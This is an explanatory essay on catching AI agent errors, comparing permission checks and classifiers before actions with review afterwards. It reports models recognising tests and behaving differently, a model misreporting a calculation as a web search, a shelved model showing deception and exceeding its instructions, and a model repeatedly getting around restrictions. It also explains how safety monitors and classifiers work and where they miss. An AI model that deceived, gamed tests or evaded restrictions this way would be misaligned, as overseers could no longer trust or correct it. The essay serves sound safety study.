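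A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in a thousand is an error, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding work. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

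The testers had no code of their own to lose, so the experiment may underestimate how careful people are with their own projects. But a bank employee who approves refunds all day may be no more attentive than the testers were. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. An earlier test used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

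It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which adds to the cost of checking. A check is worth running when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × w

where p is the share of actions that are errors, d is the share of errors the check catches, and H is the cost of an error. On the other side, c is the price of a check, f is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and w is the cost of wrongly blocking one. If the bank's check also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each wrong block costs $5, the right-hand side is $0.12 instead of $0.10. An error then has to cost more than $150 for the check to pay, up from $125.

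A stricter check can be much more expensive. Anthropic's classifier makes a quick first judgement, then takes a slower look at anything it flagged. The quick judgement alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, the bank would catch ten more errors a day, but it would wrongly block about 8,500 actions instead of 400, which would cost about $40,000 more. The stricter check would be worthwhile only if each error cost about $4,000 or more.

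Anthropic also used retrospective review to compare user approval with the classifier in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users had chosen which check to use, so differences in the work they were doing may explain some of the gap.

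### Tests that models recognise

Checks before release have another weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with real users.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed its transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 99 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question.

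A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. But in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation of its alignment 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The model reasoned about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, a broader category called "metagaming", in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

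Metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or overseen, does not always spoil a test. For its newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI separates out "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's meaning. The company measures only the reasoning the model writes down, so it could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. Retrospective review largely avoids this problem because it examines what the model did with real users.

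### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues try to get the same advantage before release. They take a recent ChatGPT conversation with identifying details removed, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare the results with their forecast from the replayed ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

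The forecasts cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that their median error over several releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When a rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

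However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the replays were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One kind was "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with a browser tool and presents this as a web search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

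Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve that software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast for coding sessions inside the company.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change things. If an untested agent had access to live systems, the replay could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only copies of online services, the rate rose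 to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

Replays are of little use for very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests that a model can recognise may still reveal serious faults. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also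 willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a bad result is more convincing than a good one. It is therefore reasonable to take Astra's results seriously even if some of the tests were easy to recognise.

Tests before release are also good value, because one set covers every later conversation. If a model has a billion conversations, a $5 million test programme costs half a cent per conversation. But a fault that the tests miss can reach millions of users, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

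Nobody can measure how much harm OpenAI prevented by scrapping Astra 6.1, because a model that is never released has no user outcomes to review. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Shavell's conditions support this objection, because a company that would pay for only part of the harm has too little reason to cancel a profitable release.

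### Checking forecasts before the event

In forecasting, researchers can compare the two kinds of check on the same models. They can test a model's forecasts for contradictions immediately, then score their accuracy after the events happen.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten logical rules to check forecasts for consistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both.

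Suppose the refund agent puts the chance that a customer is right at 30% and, when asked separately, the chance that the customer is wrong at 80%. If it sold $1 bets at those prices in reverse, offering to buy each one, anyone could sell it both for $1.10 and later pay out exactly $1, whatever the truth turned out to be. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee in this way. In the type of market they use, the profit for an event and its opposite is

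−2 × log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

where p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast for its opposite. It is zero when p + q = 1. For the agent's 30% and 80% it is about 0.013, just above the 0.01 that the researchers count as a failure.

Researchers compared several models' contradictions with their later Brier scores on two sets of questions. Models with fewer contradictions usually forecast better. For all ten rules combined, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and how the researchers measured contradictions. Errors on a general-knowledge test correlated with the same scores at 0.38 and 0.55.

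The correlation varied widely between rules. The rule about A and B reached 0.92. The rule about an event and its opposite had a correlation of up to 0.67 on questions from forecasting sites, but a negative one on questions written from news articles. The study covered few models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

Consistency is a poor goal in itself. A model that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on an event and its opposite, but its forecasts are useless. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some consistency rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

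The checks are most useful when the outcome is years away. The researchers published 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028, which developers can use to compare models now. The correlations suggest that a model whose answers often contradict each other deserves less trust, but only the results in 2028 will show whether this holds over such a long period.

### Using both

Reviewing a model's behavior afterwards can supply better tests for the next check beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave its staff limited access, and the model repeatedly got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

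OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since a series of actions may cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since. That is weak reassurance, because OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face break-in that month.

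Limiting a new agent's access reduces the number of errors it makes before a reviewer finds a fault. If the bank first gave its agent 1% of the work and reviewed all 1,000 actions each day, the review would cost $100 a day. The bad instruction would cause an average of 1.25 errors before the reviewer found one, instead of 25, and finding it would take about two days. But a fault that causes one error a day at full scale would take about four months to find, so a limited release works best against common faults.

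Outside testers can supply new cases too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and shared some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Apollo had kept secret. The classifier caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore went beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

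Checking actions beforehand can also make later reviews less informative. Blocked actions leave no outcome to learn from, and automatic checks can remove other evidence too. Anthropic collected its 52 test cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. When a classifier replaces those employees, the next test has fewer human refusals to draw on, so the company has to rely more on later review.

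A review afterwards needs something that the check beforehand didn't have, such as the merchant's confirmation, the rest of the conversation or a different model's judgement. If the bank's check stops 80 of its 100 daily errors, 20 get through, and a 5% sample contains about one of them. The same model, given the same information, would probably miss that error again.

There is very little direct evidence about whether review afterwards or a check beforehand prevents more harm. Anthropic's experiment compares two checks made beforehand, while Williams et al. and Paleka et al. study how well early measurements predict later ones. There is also no comparison of foresight and hindsight feedback on the same agent, which would be the nearest equivalent in training.

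The bank could compare the two methods in a trial, but it would need to run a separate copy of the agent for each, with its own instructions, and count the errors that reached customers. If it assigned disputes at random but used a single agent, any correction to the instructions that came out of the reviews would benefit the checked disputes too. The trial would have to last for months, because a check prevents errors from the first day, while reviews help only after the bank has found and corrected a fault.
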